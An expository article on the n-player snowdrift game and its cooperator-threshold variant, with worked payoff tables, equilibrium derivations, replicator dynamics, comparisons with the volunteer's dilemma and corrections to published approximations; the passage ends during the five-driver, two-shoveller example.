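# The n-player snowdrift game and its cooperator-threshold variant

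## The two-player snowdrift game and the ideas needed to study groups

The n-player snowdrift game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It describes a job that benefits a whole group even when only some members do it. Each of the n members decides whether to help. If at least one does, every member receives the same benefit b, and the helpers split the total cost c equally. If nobody helps, nobody receives anything. In a common variant, the job succeeds only if at least m members help, where m > 1 is the cooperator threshold. Biologists have applied games of this kind to animals and microbes that live off one another's work, and sociologists and physicists have applied them to bystanders at a crime and students who share a common room.

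The group game grew out of a game for two, which comes with a story.

### Two drivers and a snowdrift

Two drivers on their way home in a blizzard get stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. In the version on EvoLudo, a website of tutorials on evolutionary games, if both drivers stay in their cars, they have to wait until spring.

Getting home is worth b to each driver. Clearing the drift takes labour that costs c in total, and c is smaller than b. If both shovel, they split the work and each ends up with b − c/2. If only one shovels, both still get home, so the shoveller nets b − c and the other driver gets the full b. If neither shovels, both get 0. Game theorists say that a driver who shovels cooperates and a driver who stays in the car defects. With b = 1 and c = 0.6, the payoffs to one driver are:

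| | The other driver shovels | The other driver stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel (cooperate)** | b − c/2 = 0.7 | b − c = 0.4 |
| **Stay in the car (defect)** | b = 1 | 0 |

A driver's best choice depends on what the other driver does. If the other driver will not shovel, shovelling yields 0.4 and staying in the car yields 0, so the driver should shovel. If the other driver will shovel, staying in the car yields 1 and shovelling yields 0.7, so the driver should stay in the car. The gain from switching is the payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting, given what the others do. It is b − c = +0.4 against a defector and −c/2 = −0.3 against a cooperator.

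In the more famous prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up c to provide the benefit b to the other player only (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005, *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*). Two cooperators get b − c each, a lone cooperator gets −c, a defector who meets a cooperator gets b, and two defectors get 0 each. With the same numbers, these payoffs are 0.4, −0.6, 1 and 0. The gain from cooperating is −0.6 whatever the other player does, so defecting is always better.

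The snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of the two worst outcomes. In both, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and second best when both cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection comes third and lone cooperation last. The snowdrift game reverses these two because a shoveller also clears the road for himself. This order holds only if the job is worth doing alone. If c lies between b and 2b, a lone shoveller ends up with a loss but two shovellers still gain, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With b = 1 and c = 1.2, for instance, two shovellers get 0.4 each and a lone one gets −0.2.

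Both drivers benefit equally from a cleared road, whether or not they shovelled. Only the cost is unequal, since cooperators share it and defectors bear none of it. When one driver shovels, he nets 0.4 and the other nets 1; when both shovel, their payoffs are equal. The lone shoveller does worse than the driver he rescued, but better than if he had stayed in his car too. Both comparisons matter, and they favour opposite choices.

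### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection. The snowdrift game has two in which each driver makes a definite choice. In one, the first driver shovels and the second doesn't, and in the other the roles are reversed. If both drivers shovel or neither does, either one would gain by switching, so these outcomes aren't equilibria.

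Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, points out that these two equilibria work only if the players settle in advance who will do the job, and two drivers who meet as strangers in a blizzard have no way to do that.

There is a third equilibrium, which treats the drivers alike. Suppose each shovels with probability x. A driver who shovels then expects

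x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) = b − c + xc/2,

and a driver who stays in the car expects xb, since he gets home only if the other one digs. The two are equal when

x = (b − c)/(b − c/2).

With b = 1 and c = 0.6, this is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the other driver shovels with that probability, shovelling and staying put give the same average payoff, so changing plans doesn't help.

Each driver expects about 0.57, less than the 0.7 each would get if both always shovelled. With probability 0.43 × 0.43, about 18%, both stay in their cars and nobody gets home. This is why Doebeli and Hauert still class the snowdrift game as a social dilemma, meaning that individuals who each do the best they can for themselves end up worse off than if all had cooperated.

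It is also unclear why anyone would pick 0.57, since a driver at the equilibrium is indifferent between the two actions and has no particular reason to mix them in exactly that proportion. The evolutionary version of the game offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to calculate anything.

### Replicator dynamics, and mixtures that hold or break

Imagine a very large population in which a fraction x always cooperates and the rest always defect. Chance brings them together to play. Biologists and game theorists call such a population well-mixed. Replicator dynamics is the rule that a strategy spreads at a rate set by how far its payoff exceeds the population average. One can read "spreads" as having more offspring or as winning more imitators. Write f_C for the average payoff of cooperators and f_D for that of defectors. The population average is xf_C + (1 − x)f_D, and a little algebra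 turns the rule into

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone plays the same strategy, because then there is nobody of the other kind to copy. Otherwise the sign of f_C − f_D decides everything. In the two-player snowdrift game

f_C − f_D = (b − c) − x(b − c/2),

which is positive when cooperators are rare and negative when they are common. At x = 0.3, in the running example, cooperators average 0.49 and defectors 0.30, so cooperation grows. At x = 0.8 cooperators average 0.64 and defectors 0.80, so it shrinks. The two are level at x = 0.57, the same number as before, though it now stands for a share of the population where it earlier stood for one driver's probability.

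This stable mixture is called a coexistence point. If the share of cooperators rises above it, defectors earn more and the share falls back; if the share drops below it, cooperators earn more and the share recovers. One of EvoLudo's simulations starts with almost no defectors and still settles at roughly 40% cooperators and 60% defectors, as the formula predicts when c is three quarters of b. Populations made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors are also rest points, but they are unstable. A single cooperator among defectors earns 0.4 while they earn nothing, and a single defector among cooperators earns 1 while they earn 0.7, so each type can invade the other.

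Mixtures can also be unstable. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, give a simple case in which two players must both work for the job to succeed, and a player who works alone spends c/2 for nothing. Defectors always get 0, and cooperators average xb − c/2. The two payoffs are equal at x = c/(2b), which is 0.3 in the running example. At x = 0.35 cooperators earn 0.05, and their share grows until everyone cooperates. At x = 0.25 they lose 0.05 and die out. The mixture at x = 0.3 is a tipping point, where the population never settles, and whether it starts above or below that point determines which outcome it reaches.

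The mixture is stable if f_C − f_D changes from positive to negative as x increases, and unstable if it changes from negative to positive. The same test works for groups of any size if we replace the average over a single partner with an average over all the groups a player might be in.

### Two related games for groups

The public goods game is the standard group version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each contributor pays a fixed cost c into a pot, the pot is multiplied by a factor r greater than 1 and smaller than n, and all n members receive equal shares, including those who paid nothing. *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) gives the payoffs with k contributors as rkc/n for a defector and rkc/n − c for a contributor. A contributor gets back only rc/n from his own payment, which is less than c because r is smaller than n. He therefore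 loses the same amount by contributing, c − rc/n, however many others contribute.

In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, one volunteer is enough to provide a collective good. Diekmann (1985) introduced the game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Everybody gets b if at least one member volunteers, and each volunteer loses the full c, even if others volunteer too. In Archetti's example, an animal that spots a predator can give the alarm at some risk to itself. A second alarm call is as risky as the first but gives the group no further benefit.

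The snowdrift game shares its benefit with the volunteer's dilemma and differs in the bill. For five players with b = 1 and c = 0.6, and r = 3 in the public goods game, the payoffs are:

| Cooperators (k) | Public goods: contributor | Public goods: defector | Volunteer's dilemma: volunteer | Snowdrift: cooperator | Defector in either of the last two games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | – | 0 |
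| 1 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.20 | – | 0.40 | 0.88 | – |

A player's gain from cooperating is a cooperator's payoff in one row minus a defector's payoff in the row above. In the public goods game this difference is always −0.24. In the other two games it is +0.40 for the first cooperator and negative after that, though in the snowdrift game the loss gets smaller as more people share the work.

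Sharing the cost makes people more willing to help. In the two-player volunteer's dilemma, each player volunteers with probability 1 − c/b at the mixed equilibrium. In the example this is 0.4, compared with 0.57 when volunteers share the cost. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, show that with two players cost sharing exactly doubles the odds of volunteering for any b and c (here from 2 to 3 up to 4 to 3). They also note that the mixed equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma gives an average payoff of only b − c, which a player can guarantee by volunteering, so it is hard to see why anyone would randomise. When costs are shared, the average payoff is higher than b − c.

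### Where the model came from

The two-player game has had several names. Archetti traces it from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race at each other and the first to swerve loses face (Rapoport and Chammah, 1966), through the hawk-dove game, in which two animals contest a resource (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), to the snowdrift game in Robert Sugden's 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. The sociologist Diekmann had already published the volunteer's dilemma, a simple model of the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that larger groups fall further short of the collective goods they need. Weesie and Franzen added cost sharing to Diekmann's model in 1998. *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions*, by the physicists Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2007), extended the snowdrift game to groups of any size, and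 Souza and colleagues added the cooperator threshold two years later.

The 1998 and 2007 papers contain the same game. In both, a cooperator gets b − c/k, a defector gets b if anyone cooperates, and everyone gets 0 if nobody does. The equilibrium equation is also the same polynomial, written with different letters. Even the examples are similar, with volunteers cleaning and painting a community centre in Weesie and Franzen, and students cleaning a common room in Zheng and colleagues. Yet Zheng and colleagues wrote that "the model is original", and they cited neither Diekmann nor Weesie and Franzen. They did add an evolutionary treatment, with replicator dynamics and simulations in place of players who work out an equilibrium. Much of the later work in physics and biology starts from their paper, so a reader who follows its citations back can easily miss the earlier work in sociology.

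They based their claim to originality on the difference between their group game and models in which a player meets each member of the group in a separate two-player game and adds up the results. The two approaches do give different payoffs. A defector whose four companions include one cooperator gets home in only one of four separate games, for an average payoff of 0.25. In the group game, the one cooperator clears the road for everybody, so the defector gets 1.

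There are other ways to extend the two-player game to groups. The hawk-dove and snowdrift games are equivalent for two players, but *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (2017) explains that they differ in larger groups because a finished job benefits everyone, while in a fight over a resource only one type of player gets any of it. Hauert and colleagues also describe a group snowdrift game in which each further cooperator adds less benefit than the one before and every cooperator pays the full cost. If later cooperators add nothing, this game becomes the volunteer's dilemma. Two papers on the n-player snowdrift game may well use different payoffs, so it is worth checking whether the cooperators split the cost.

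Souza and colleagues model n drivers who meet at a snow-blocked crossroads, where a minimum number must shovel to clear the road. This threshold exists because people can shovel only so fast, and if the crew is too small, a new drift may block the road before they have cleared the old one.

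## The n-player game when one cooperator is enough

If a single shoveller can clear the road, the cooperator threshold m is 1. Each of the k cooperators then gets b − c/k and each defector gets b. If k is 0, nobody gets anything.

In the running example, with five drivers, b = 1 and c = 0.6, a driver's gain from switching to shoveling is +0.40 when none of the other four shovels. The gain is −0.30, −0.20, −0.15 and −0.12 when one, two, three and four of them shovel, respectively.

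Weesie and Franzen also consider a cost that cannot be divided, so the volunteers draw lots and the loser pays all of c. A volunteer still pays c/k on average, so players who care only about their average payoff behave the same under both rules. Risk-averse players volunteer less often under the lottery, because they might have to pay all of c.

### Equilibria with fixed roles

The game has exactly n equilibria in which no player randomizes, and in each of them one player cooperates and the rest defect. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Koh, Kumar and Goh, 2024) gives a short proof. If nobody cooperates, any player can raise their payoff from 0 to b − c by cooperating. If k ≥ 2 players cooperate, any of them can raise their payoff from b − c/k to b by defecting. If exactly one player cooperates, defecting would lower that player's payoff from b − c to 0, and cooperating would lower any other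 player's payoff from b to b − c/2.

As in the two-player game, the players have to settle in advance who will do the work.

There are also equilibria in which only some of the roles are fixed. Suppose one driver never shovels and the other four randomise as they would in a group of four. Each of the four is indifferent between shovelling and not shovelling. The fifth does worse by shovelling, because four others might shovel, whereas each of the four has only three others who might. These equilibria, too, work only if everybody knows who has which role.

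### The equilibrium for players who are all alike

When nothing distinguishes the players, they need an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. Neither "always cooperate" nor "always defect" gives such an equilibrium, so each player must cooperate with some probability x between 0 and 1. To find x, we consider one player and assume that each of the other n − 1 cooperates independently with probability x.

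A player's choice decides whether the task succeeds only if none of the others cooperates. He is then the pivotal player, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(n−1), so cooperating adds b(1 − x)^(n−1) to his expected benefit.

Against this stands his expected share of the cost. If j of the others cooperate he pays c/(j + 1), so on average he pays

c × the sum over j from 0 to n − 1 of C(n−1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(n−1−j) / (j + 1),

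where C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n − 1. Because C(n−1, j)/(j + 1) equals C(n, j+1)/n, the sum turns into the probabilities of finding 1, 2, … or n cooperators among n players, divided by nx. Those probabilities add up to 1 − (1 − x)^n, which leaves

expected share of the cost = c[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx).

The same result follows from group averages. A group's expected total cost is c times the probability that it contains at least one cooperator, and its expected number of cooperators is nx. Dividing the first expectation by the second gives the average cost per cooperator.

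At the equilibrium the extra benefit and the expected cost are equal:

b(1 − x)^(n−1) = c[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx).

Multiplying both sides by nx and rearranging gives

c(1 − x)^n + nbx(1 − x)^(n−1) − c = 0.

For n = 2 this equation reduces to the earlier formula x = (b − c)/(b − c/2). Zheng and colleagues note that it has a closed-form solution only up to n = 4. Larger n requires a numerical solution.

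Multiplying by nx gives the equation a root at x = 0, which is not an equilibrium because a lone cooperator among defectors gains b − c. Weesie and Franzen prove that there is exactly one other root between 0 and 1. The left-hand side starts at 0 when x = 0, rises until x = (b − c)/(nb − c), and then falls to −c at x = 1, so it crosses zero exactly once on the way down.

For the five drivers the equation becomes (1 − x)^4 × (0.6 + 4.4x) = 0.6, which gives x ≈ 0.205. A driver is then pivotal with probability 0.795^4 ≈ 0.40, so shovelling raises his expected benefit by 0.40, which equals his expected share of the cost. Nobody shovels in about 32% of groups, one driver does in 41%, two do in 21%, and three or more do in 6%. The provision probability, the chance that a group contains enough cooperators for the task to succeed, is 1 − 0.795^5 ≈ 0.68.

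Each driver's average payoff is about 0.60. Koh and colleagues derive this from the group's total payoff, which is nb − c whenever the task succeeds, whoever did the work. Each player therefore expects (b − c/n) times the provision probability, here 0.88 × 0.68. Weesie and Franzen point out that all the players would do better to commit in advance to a lottery that picks one of them to do the job. Each driver would then expect 0.88.

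### The same number as a share of a population

Zheng and colleagues derived the same equation from replicator dynamics. In a well-mixed population where a fraction x always cooperates, each of a player's n − 1 co-players is a cooperator with probability x, just as if each one randomised and cooperated with that probability. Cooperation and defection earn the same on average at both the mixed equilibrium and the mixed rest point, so x is the same at both, as in the two-player game.

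Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, write out the two averages:

f_C = b − c[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx) and f_D = b[1 − (1 − x)^(n−1)].

As with two players, cooperators earn more than defectors when they are rare (close to b − c, against 0) and less when they are common (close to b − c/n, against b), so the mixture is the only stable rest point. In the running example, cooperators earn 0.51 and defectors 0.34 at x = 0.1, while at x = 0.4 cooperators earn 0.72 and defectors 0.87. From both values the population moves towards the coexistence point, x = 0.205.

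We can show all this without solving the equation. The difference f_C − f_D is a weighted average of the gains from switching, with weights that depend on x. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, 2013) uses the theory of polynomials to show that the sequence of signs of these gains closely constrains how many rest points there are and which are stable. Here the gains change sign once, from plus to minus, so there is one mixed rest point and it is stable for every n and every c between 0 and b.

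Zheng and colleagues also checked the equation with simulations, including one set with 2,000 agents in groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10. At each step, a randomly chosen agent played one game with random companions and compared its payoff with that of another random agent from a separate group. If the other agent had earned more, the first copied its strategy with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs divided by b. After 100,000 steps, the shares of cooperators, averaged over 100 runs, were close to the equation's solutions.

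Fontanari and Santos find this agreement somewhat surprising because the replicator equation uses average payoffs, whereas the simulated agents compared the results of single games. They call a firmer mathematical justification an open problem. For this copying rule, though, the agreement follows because the probability of switching is proportional to the difference in payoff, so lucky and unlucky results cancel on average. In a large population, the expected flow from defection to cooperation, minus the flow back, is x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)/b, which is the right-hand side of the replicator equation apart from the constant 1/b.

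### Larger groups, with and without cost sharing

Weesie and Franzen prove that both x and the provision probability fall as the group grows, provided that b and c stay the same. Both also fall when c rises and increase when b rises. The same is true of the volunteer's dilemma, in which every volunteer pays the full c. There a player is indifferent when b(1 − x)^(n−1) = c, and hence

x = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), with a provision probability of 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

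With b = 1 and c = 0.6 the two games compare as follows:

| Group size n | Snowdrift: x | Snowdrift: average number of cooperators, nx | Snowdrift: provision | Volunteer's dilemma: x | Volunteer's dilemma: provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.571 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.400 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.205 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.120 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.055 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.027 | 0.42 |
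| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.0051 | 0.40 |

Each player helps less often in a larger group. At any given x, having more companions makes it more likely that somebody else will do the job, so x has to fall until being pivotal is likely enough to justify the cost. Social psychologists attribute the same pattern among bystanders to diffusion of responsibility, in which people hold back because they expect others to act. In the snowdrift game, the pattern follows from the payoffs alone, even if players feel no responsibility.

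The fall in provision is less obvious, because a larger group also has more potential helpers. In the table the average number of cooperators hardly changes, falling from 1.14 in a pair to 0.95 in a group of 100, but chance spreads them more unevenly over the groups as group size grows. Two players who each help with probability 0.57 both hold back 18% of the time. A very large group with the same average of 1.14 helpers, where each member acts independently with a tiny probability, would have none 32% of the time. The same effect appears at lower costs. With c/b = 0.2 the average number of cooperators rises with group size, from 1.8 in a pair to about 2.7 in a very large group, yet provision still falls from 0.99 to 0.93.

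These predictions assume that all players randomise at the equilibrium rate. The predicted decline in provision did not appear in Weesie and Franzen's own experiment with students.

Cost sharing raises the probability of provision in the five-driver example from 0.47 to 0.68 because a driver who cooperates can break even while being pivotal less often. A driver is pivotal when all the others hold back. In the volunteer's dilemma, this must happen with probability c/b = 0.6 for him to break even. When cooperators share the cost, his expected cost is 0.40b, so a probability of 0.40 is enough. Drivers therefore hold back less often, and the group is less likely to fail.

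How much sharing helps depends on the cost. Weesie and Franzen calculate that it never raises the provision probability by much more than 0.2, whatever the group size. The increase is largest at c/b = 0.74 in pairs and at about 0.54 in very large groups. Almost every group succeeds without sharing when c/b is close to 0, and almost every group fails even with sharing when c/b is close to 1. The relative increase grows with the cost, and sharing comes close to doubling both x and the provision probability as c approaches b.

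### What happens in very large groups

For c/b = 0.6 the table suggests that provision levels off at a little over 0.6. Weesie and Franzen work out the limit. As n grows, x shrinks towards zero, but the average number of cooperators nx approaches a positive number w. Replace x by w/n in the equilibrium equation. For large n, both (1 − x)^n and (1 − x)^(n−1) approach e^(−w), so the equation becomes

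ce^(−w) + bwe^(−w) − c = 0,

and multiplying by e^w and rearranging gives

w/(e^w − 1) = c/b.

The left-hand side falls steadily from 1 to 0 as w goes from 0 to infinity, so the equation has exactly one positive solution for every c between 0 and b. In a very large group, the number of cooperators follows a Poisson distribution with mean w, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. The chance of no cooperators is e^(−w), so the provision probability approaches 1 − e^(−w).

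For c/b = 0.6 the solution is w ≈ 0.947, and the provision probability tends to 0.61. A million strangers at the crossroads would therefore remain stuck about 39% of the time, with less than one person shovelling on average. For c/b = 0.5, Koh and colleagues give w ≈ 1.256, so the limit is about 0.72. In the volunteer's dilemma the limit is 1 − c/b, or 0.40 when c/b = 0.6.

Failure therefore remains possible however large the group. Many people could split the work, but only about w turn up, so each cooperator shares it with few others. If more came, each would have less work to do but would also be less likely to be needed, and members would do better to stay away.

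The next table shows how much the cost matters. Its last column gives Zheng and colleagues' approximation of nx in a large group.

| c/b | x for n = 5 | Provision for n = 5 | w | Provision in very large groups | Approximate nx (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.464 | 0.96 | 2.66 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.85 | 1.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.205 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
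| 0.8 | 0.101 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

### An approximation that is too low

Zheng and colleagues wanted a formula for large groups too, and obtained

x ≈ 2(1 − c/b)/((n − 1)(2 − c/b)).

The approximate formula correctly implies that x falls in proportion to 1/n, but its coefficient is too small. For five drivers it gives x ≈ 0.143 instead of the exact 0.205, which puts the probability that at least one driver shovels at 0.54 instead of 0.68. In very large groups with c/b = 0.6, it gives an average of 0.57 cooperators, about 40% below the true 0.95. The error is much larger when c/b is small, and at c/b = 0.2 the formula gives only a third of the correct number.

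The formula comes from expanding (1 − x)^n and (1 − x)^(n−1) in powers of x and dropping everything beyond the second power. The mistake is to assume that a small x justifies this. The terms are roughly powers of nx, so nx must be small too, but nx tends to w, which is close to 1 or above it unless the cost c is nearly as large as the benefit b. Fontanari and Santos say that the formula is valid only when c/b is close to 1, and they give the correct limit, which Weesie and Franzen had published in 1998.

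Near c/b = 1, the approximation x ≈ 2(1 − c/b)/(n − 1) is simpler than Zheng and colleagues' and more accurate in large groups. For c/b = 0.8, the true value of nx approaches 0.43 as n grows, while the simpler formula gives 0.40 and theirs gives 0.33. For pairs, their formula is more accurate because it is exact at n = 2. The error in their approximation does not affect the curves they compared with their simulations, which they computed from the exact equation.

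### When company makes the work much cheaper

So far a larger group has always been less likely to succeed. That result depends on how each helper's cost falls as more people help. With equal sharing, the total cost stays at c. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, study tasks where more helpers also lower the total cost. Their examples include whistleblowing, where retaliation becomes less practical as more people come forward, and naval patrols against pirates, where each country can guard the stretch of sea nearest its own coast.

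In their model the benefit b is 1, and if k players volunteer, each pays c^k, that is, c multiplied by itself k times. With c = 0.3 a lone volunteer pays 0.3, two pay 0.09 each and three pay 0.027 each. A player who volunteers expects to pay c(1 − x + cx)^(n−1), and he is indifferent when this equals his chance of being pivotal:

(1 − x)^(n−1) = c(1 − x + cx)^(n−1).

Taking the (n − 1)th root of both sides turns this into a linear equation. With a = c^(1/(n−1)), the solution is

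x = (1 − a)/(1 − a + ac).

So this version, unlike the one with equal sharing, has an explicit formula for every group size.

Each player still volunteers less often in a larger group. How group size affects the provision probability depends on c, and Amir and colleagues distinguish three cases. If c is low enough, the probability rises with every increase in group size. For intermediate values it falls at first and then rises, and for high values it always falls. The running example, with c = 0.6, belongs to the last case. Its provision probability drops from 0.78 in pairs to 0.64 in groups of five, and then towards 0.57 as groups grow further. Equal sharing gives a higher probability for five players, 0.68, because c^k is smaller than c/k only if c is low or k is large. At c = 0.6, the cost to each of two volunteers is 0.36 under the exponential rule and 0.30 under equal sharing.

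Groups do better as they grow from pairs upwards only if c is below about 0.15. At c = 0.1, for example, a pair fails about 12 times in 100,000 and a group of five about 2 times. The average number of volunteers rises from 2 in a pair towards 23 in a very large group, because a volunteer who expects even a few others to join bears almost none of the cost. With that many volunteers on average, it is extremely rare for nobody to volunteer.

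The reversal is very small. In this model, a very large group is more likely to succeed than a pair only when c is below about 0.27, and at those costs a pair already succeeds more than 99% of the time. If real large groups do noticeably better than small ones, exponential savings can't explain much of the difference. The savings matter more because they keep large groups from getting worse. At c = 0.2, the probability of success under equal sharing falls from 0.99 in pairs to 0.93 in very large groups, while under the exponential rule it stays above 0.997 at every size.

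## What changes when a minimum number of cooperators is needed

Some jobs are too big for one person. Souza and colleagues give two examples. An Amish community can build a church without everyone's help, but a single builder can't do it. When heavy rain sets in, a minimum number of people must stack sandbags into a levee before the water rises too far. In both cases, extra people reduce each person's share of the work, but they don't make the church or levee worth more to those who use it.

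If at least m members cooperate, the payoffs are the same as before, with each of the k cooperators getting b − c/k and each defector getting b. If fewer than m cooperate, the task fails, each cooperator loses c/m, and defectors get 0. Souza and colleagues set the loss at c/m because they assume that m people working as hard as they can are just able to do the job, so c/m is the most that anyone can contribute. When there are fewer than m cooperators, each contributes this maximum and the job still fails. Souza and colleagues also assume that all members are equally able, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

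Suppose that two of the five drivers must shovel before the road is clear. With b = 1 and c = 0.6, the payoffs are:

| Cooperators (k) | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.88 | – |

When two shovellers are needed, a driver's gain from switching to shovelling is −0.30 if none of the other four shovels, +0.70 if exactly one does, and −0.20, −0.15 and −0.12 if two, three or four do. When one shoveller was enough, a driver who shovelled alone gained 0.40.

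### Equilibria with fixed roles

If the players can settle in advance who will cooperate, a threshold of 2 or more adds an equilibrium in which nobody does. A lone cooperator loses c/m and achieves nothing, so when everyone defects, no player gains by switching alone.

Every outcome with exactly m cooperators is also an equilibrium if c/m is less than b. Each cooperator nets b − c/m and would get 0 by quitting, because the remaining m − 1 would fail. A defector already gets b and would only take on a share of the cost by joining. No other outcome with fixed roles is an equilibrium. If more than m members work, any of them can stop without harming the result, and if some work but fewer than m, each of them saves c/m by stopping. The five drivers therefore have eleven such equilibria, one for each of the ten possible pairs of shovellers and one in which everybody stays in the car.

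The condition c/m < b allows the total cost to exceed the benefit to any one member. Suppose b = 1, c = 1.2 and three drivers must shovel. Each of the three bears a cost of 0.4 and gets home, for a net payoff of 0.6. Each is pivotal, since all are stuck if any one of them stops, so none has a reason to stop. With the same cost and a threshold of 1, nobody would shovel. A lone shoveller would lose 0.2, and three who agreed to share the work would each do better by leaving it to the other two.

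Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, use the same payoffs but give c > b/m as the condition under which nobody ever gains by cooperating. The correct condition for these payoffs is c > mb. For the two-shoveller task with b = 1, cooperation becomes pointless when c exceeds 2, not 0.5 as the printed condition implies.

### When cooperating pays in a random group

Members of a well-mixed population can't agree on who will cooperate, so, as before, each of a player's n − 1 companions cooperates with probability x.

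Cooperating changes the result only if exactly m − 1 of the others cooperate. The player is pivotal in that case alone, so cooperating adds

b × C(n−1, m−1) x^(m−1) (1 − x)^(n−m)

to his expected benefit. With m = 1 this reduces to b(1 − x)^(n−1), the term from the game without a threshold.

The group averages used earlier also give the expected cost. A group with k cooperators spends c if k is at least m, and ck/m if k is smaller. Write P(k) for the probability that a group of n contains exactly k cooperators. On average a group then spends cS(x), where

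S(x) = 1 − the sum over k from 0 to m − 1 of (1 − k/m)P(k).

Since a group has nx cooperators on average, each of them expects to pay cS(x)/(nx). The payoff difference is therefore

f_C − f_D = b × C(n−1, m−1) x^(m−1) (1 − x)^(n−m) − cS(x)/(nx).

Multiplying by nx makes the equation easier to read, because n × C(n−1, m−1) equals m × C(n, m):

nx(f_C − f_D) = b × mP(m) − cS(x).

The average number of pivotal cooperators in a group is mP(m), because a group with exactly m cooperators has m pivotal ones and any other group has none. Cooperators do better than defectors when the benefit multiplied by this number exceeds the group's average spending.

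### Two rest points or none

Except in special cases such as m = n, this equation has no convenient solution for x. Souza and colleagues get round the difficulty by reversing the question. They ask which cost-to-benefit ratio would make a given x a rest point. Setting the difference to zero gives

G(x) = mP(m)/S(x),

and the payoff difference becomes nx(f_C − f_D) = S(x)(bG(x) − c). Because S(x) is positive, cooperators earn more than defectors wherever G(x) is greater than c/b and less wherever it is smaller. Rest points lie where a curve, G(x), crosses a horizontal line at height c/b.

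Their theorem covers thresholds greater than 1 and smaller than n. It states that there is a critical value of c/b with the following properties:

- Above the critical value there is no mixed rest point, and cooperation always dies out.
- Below it there are exactly two. The lower one is a tipping point and the upper one is a coexistence point.
- At exactly the critical value the two merge into one.

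The proof comes down to showing that G has a single peak. G is 0 at x = 0, where no group has any cooperators, and 0 at x = 1, where every group has more than m. Souza and colleagues differentiate G and find that its slope has the same sign as

H(x) = m − nx − (1/m) × the sum over k from 0 to m − 1 of (m − k)² P(k).

H starts at 0, rises at first, and ends at m − n, which is negative. If H is concave, meaning that its slope never rises, it can cross zero only once on the way down. Souza and colleagues establish this by a long expansion, but there is a shorter proof. The sum in H is the group average of a quantity that equals (m − k)² below the threshold and 0 from there on. This quantity is convex in k, and Peña notes that averaging over randomly drawn groups preserves convexity, so the sum is convex in x. H is a straight line minus this sum, so it is concave.

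G therefore rises to a single peak and then falls. A horizontal line below the peak crosses G twice, and a line above the peak does not cross it. At the first crossing G is rising, so f_C − f_D changes from negative to positive and the mixture is unstable. At the second crossing G is falling, so f_C − f_D changes from positive to negative and the mixture is stable.

At the critical value, the line at c/b touches the peak of G. Cooperators then earn less than defectors on both sides of this point, so a population with more cooperators drifts down to it, and one with slightly fewer loses them all. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person snowdrift game* (Sui, Cong and colleagues, 2015) reproduces the theorem as a special case of its own model, but says that cooperation rises to 100% from above this point. That can't be right, since G is below c/b there.

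Peña proves a more general result in fewer steps. The gain from switching to cooperation is negative with fewer than m − 1 other cooperators, positive with exactly m − 1, and negative with more. Because the sign changes twice, there are either two mixed rest points, which may coincide, or none. Raising c lowers every gain and therefore the maximum of f_C − f_D. This maximum is positive at c = 0 and negative at c = mb, so it equals zero at exactly one value of c in between. The argument holds however the cooperators divide the cost, provided each of them always pays something.

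The theorem also implies that cooperation can end abruptly. Without a threshold, the share of cooperators shrinks smoothly to zero as c approaches b. With a threshold, the coexistence point is still well above zero when it disappears, so if the cost rises slightly past the critical value, the population falls to universal defection. Lowering the cost again doesn't bring the cooperators back, because the population is now below the tipping point.

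### Five drivers, two of whom must shovel

For n = 5 and m = 2, the curve is

G(x) = 20x²(1 − x)³/[1 − (1 − x)^5 − 2.5x(1 − x)^4].

The curve rises from 0.59 at x = 0.1 to 0.88 at x = 0.2, peaks at about 0.95 near x = 0.29, and falls to 0.87 at x = 0.4 and 0.27 at x = 0.7. The critical c/b is therefore about 0.95. The running example's c/b of 0.6 is well below that, and a line at this value crosses the curve at x ≈ 0.10 and x ≈ 0.55.

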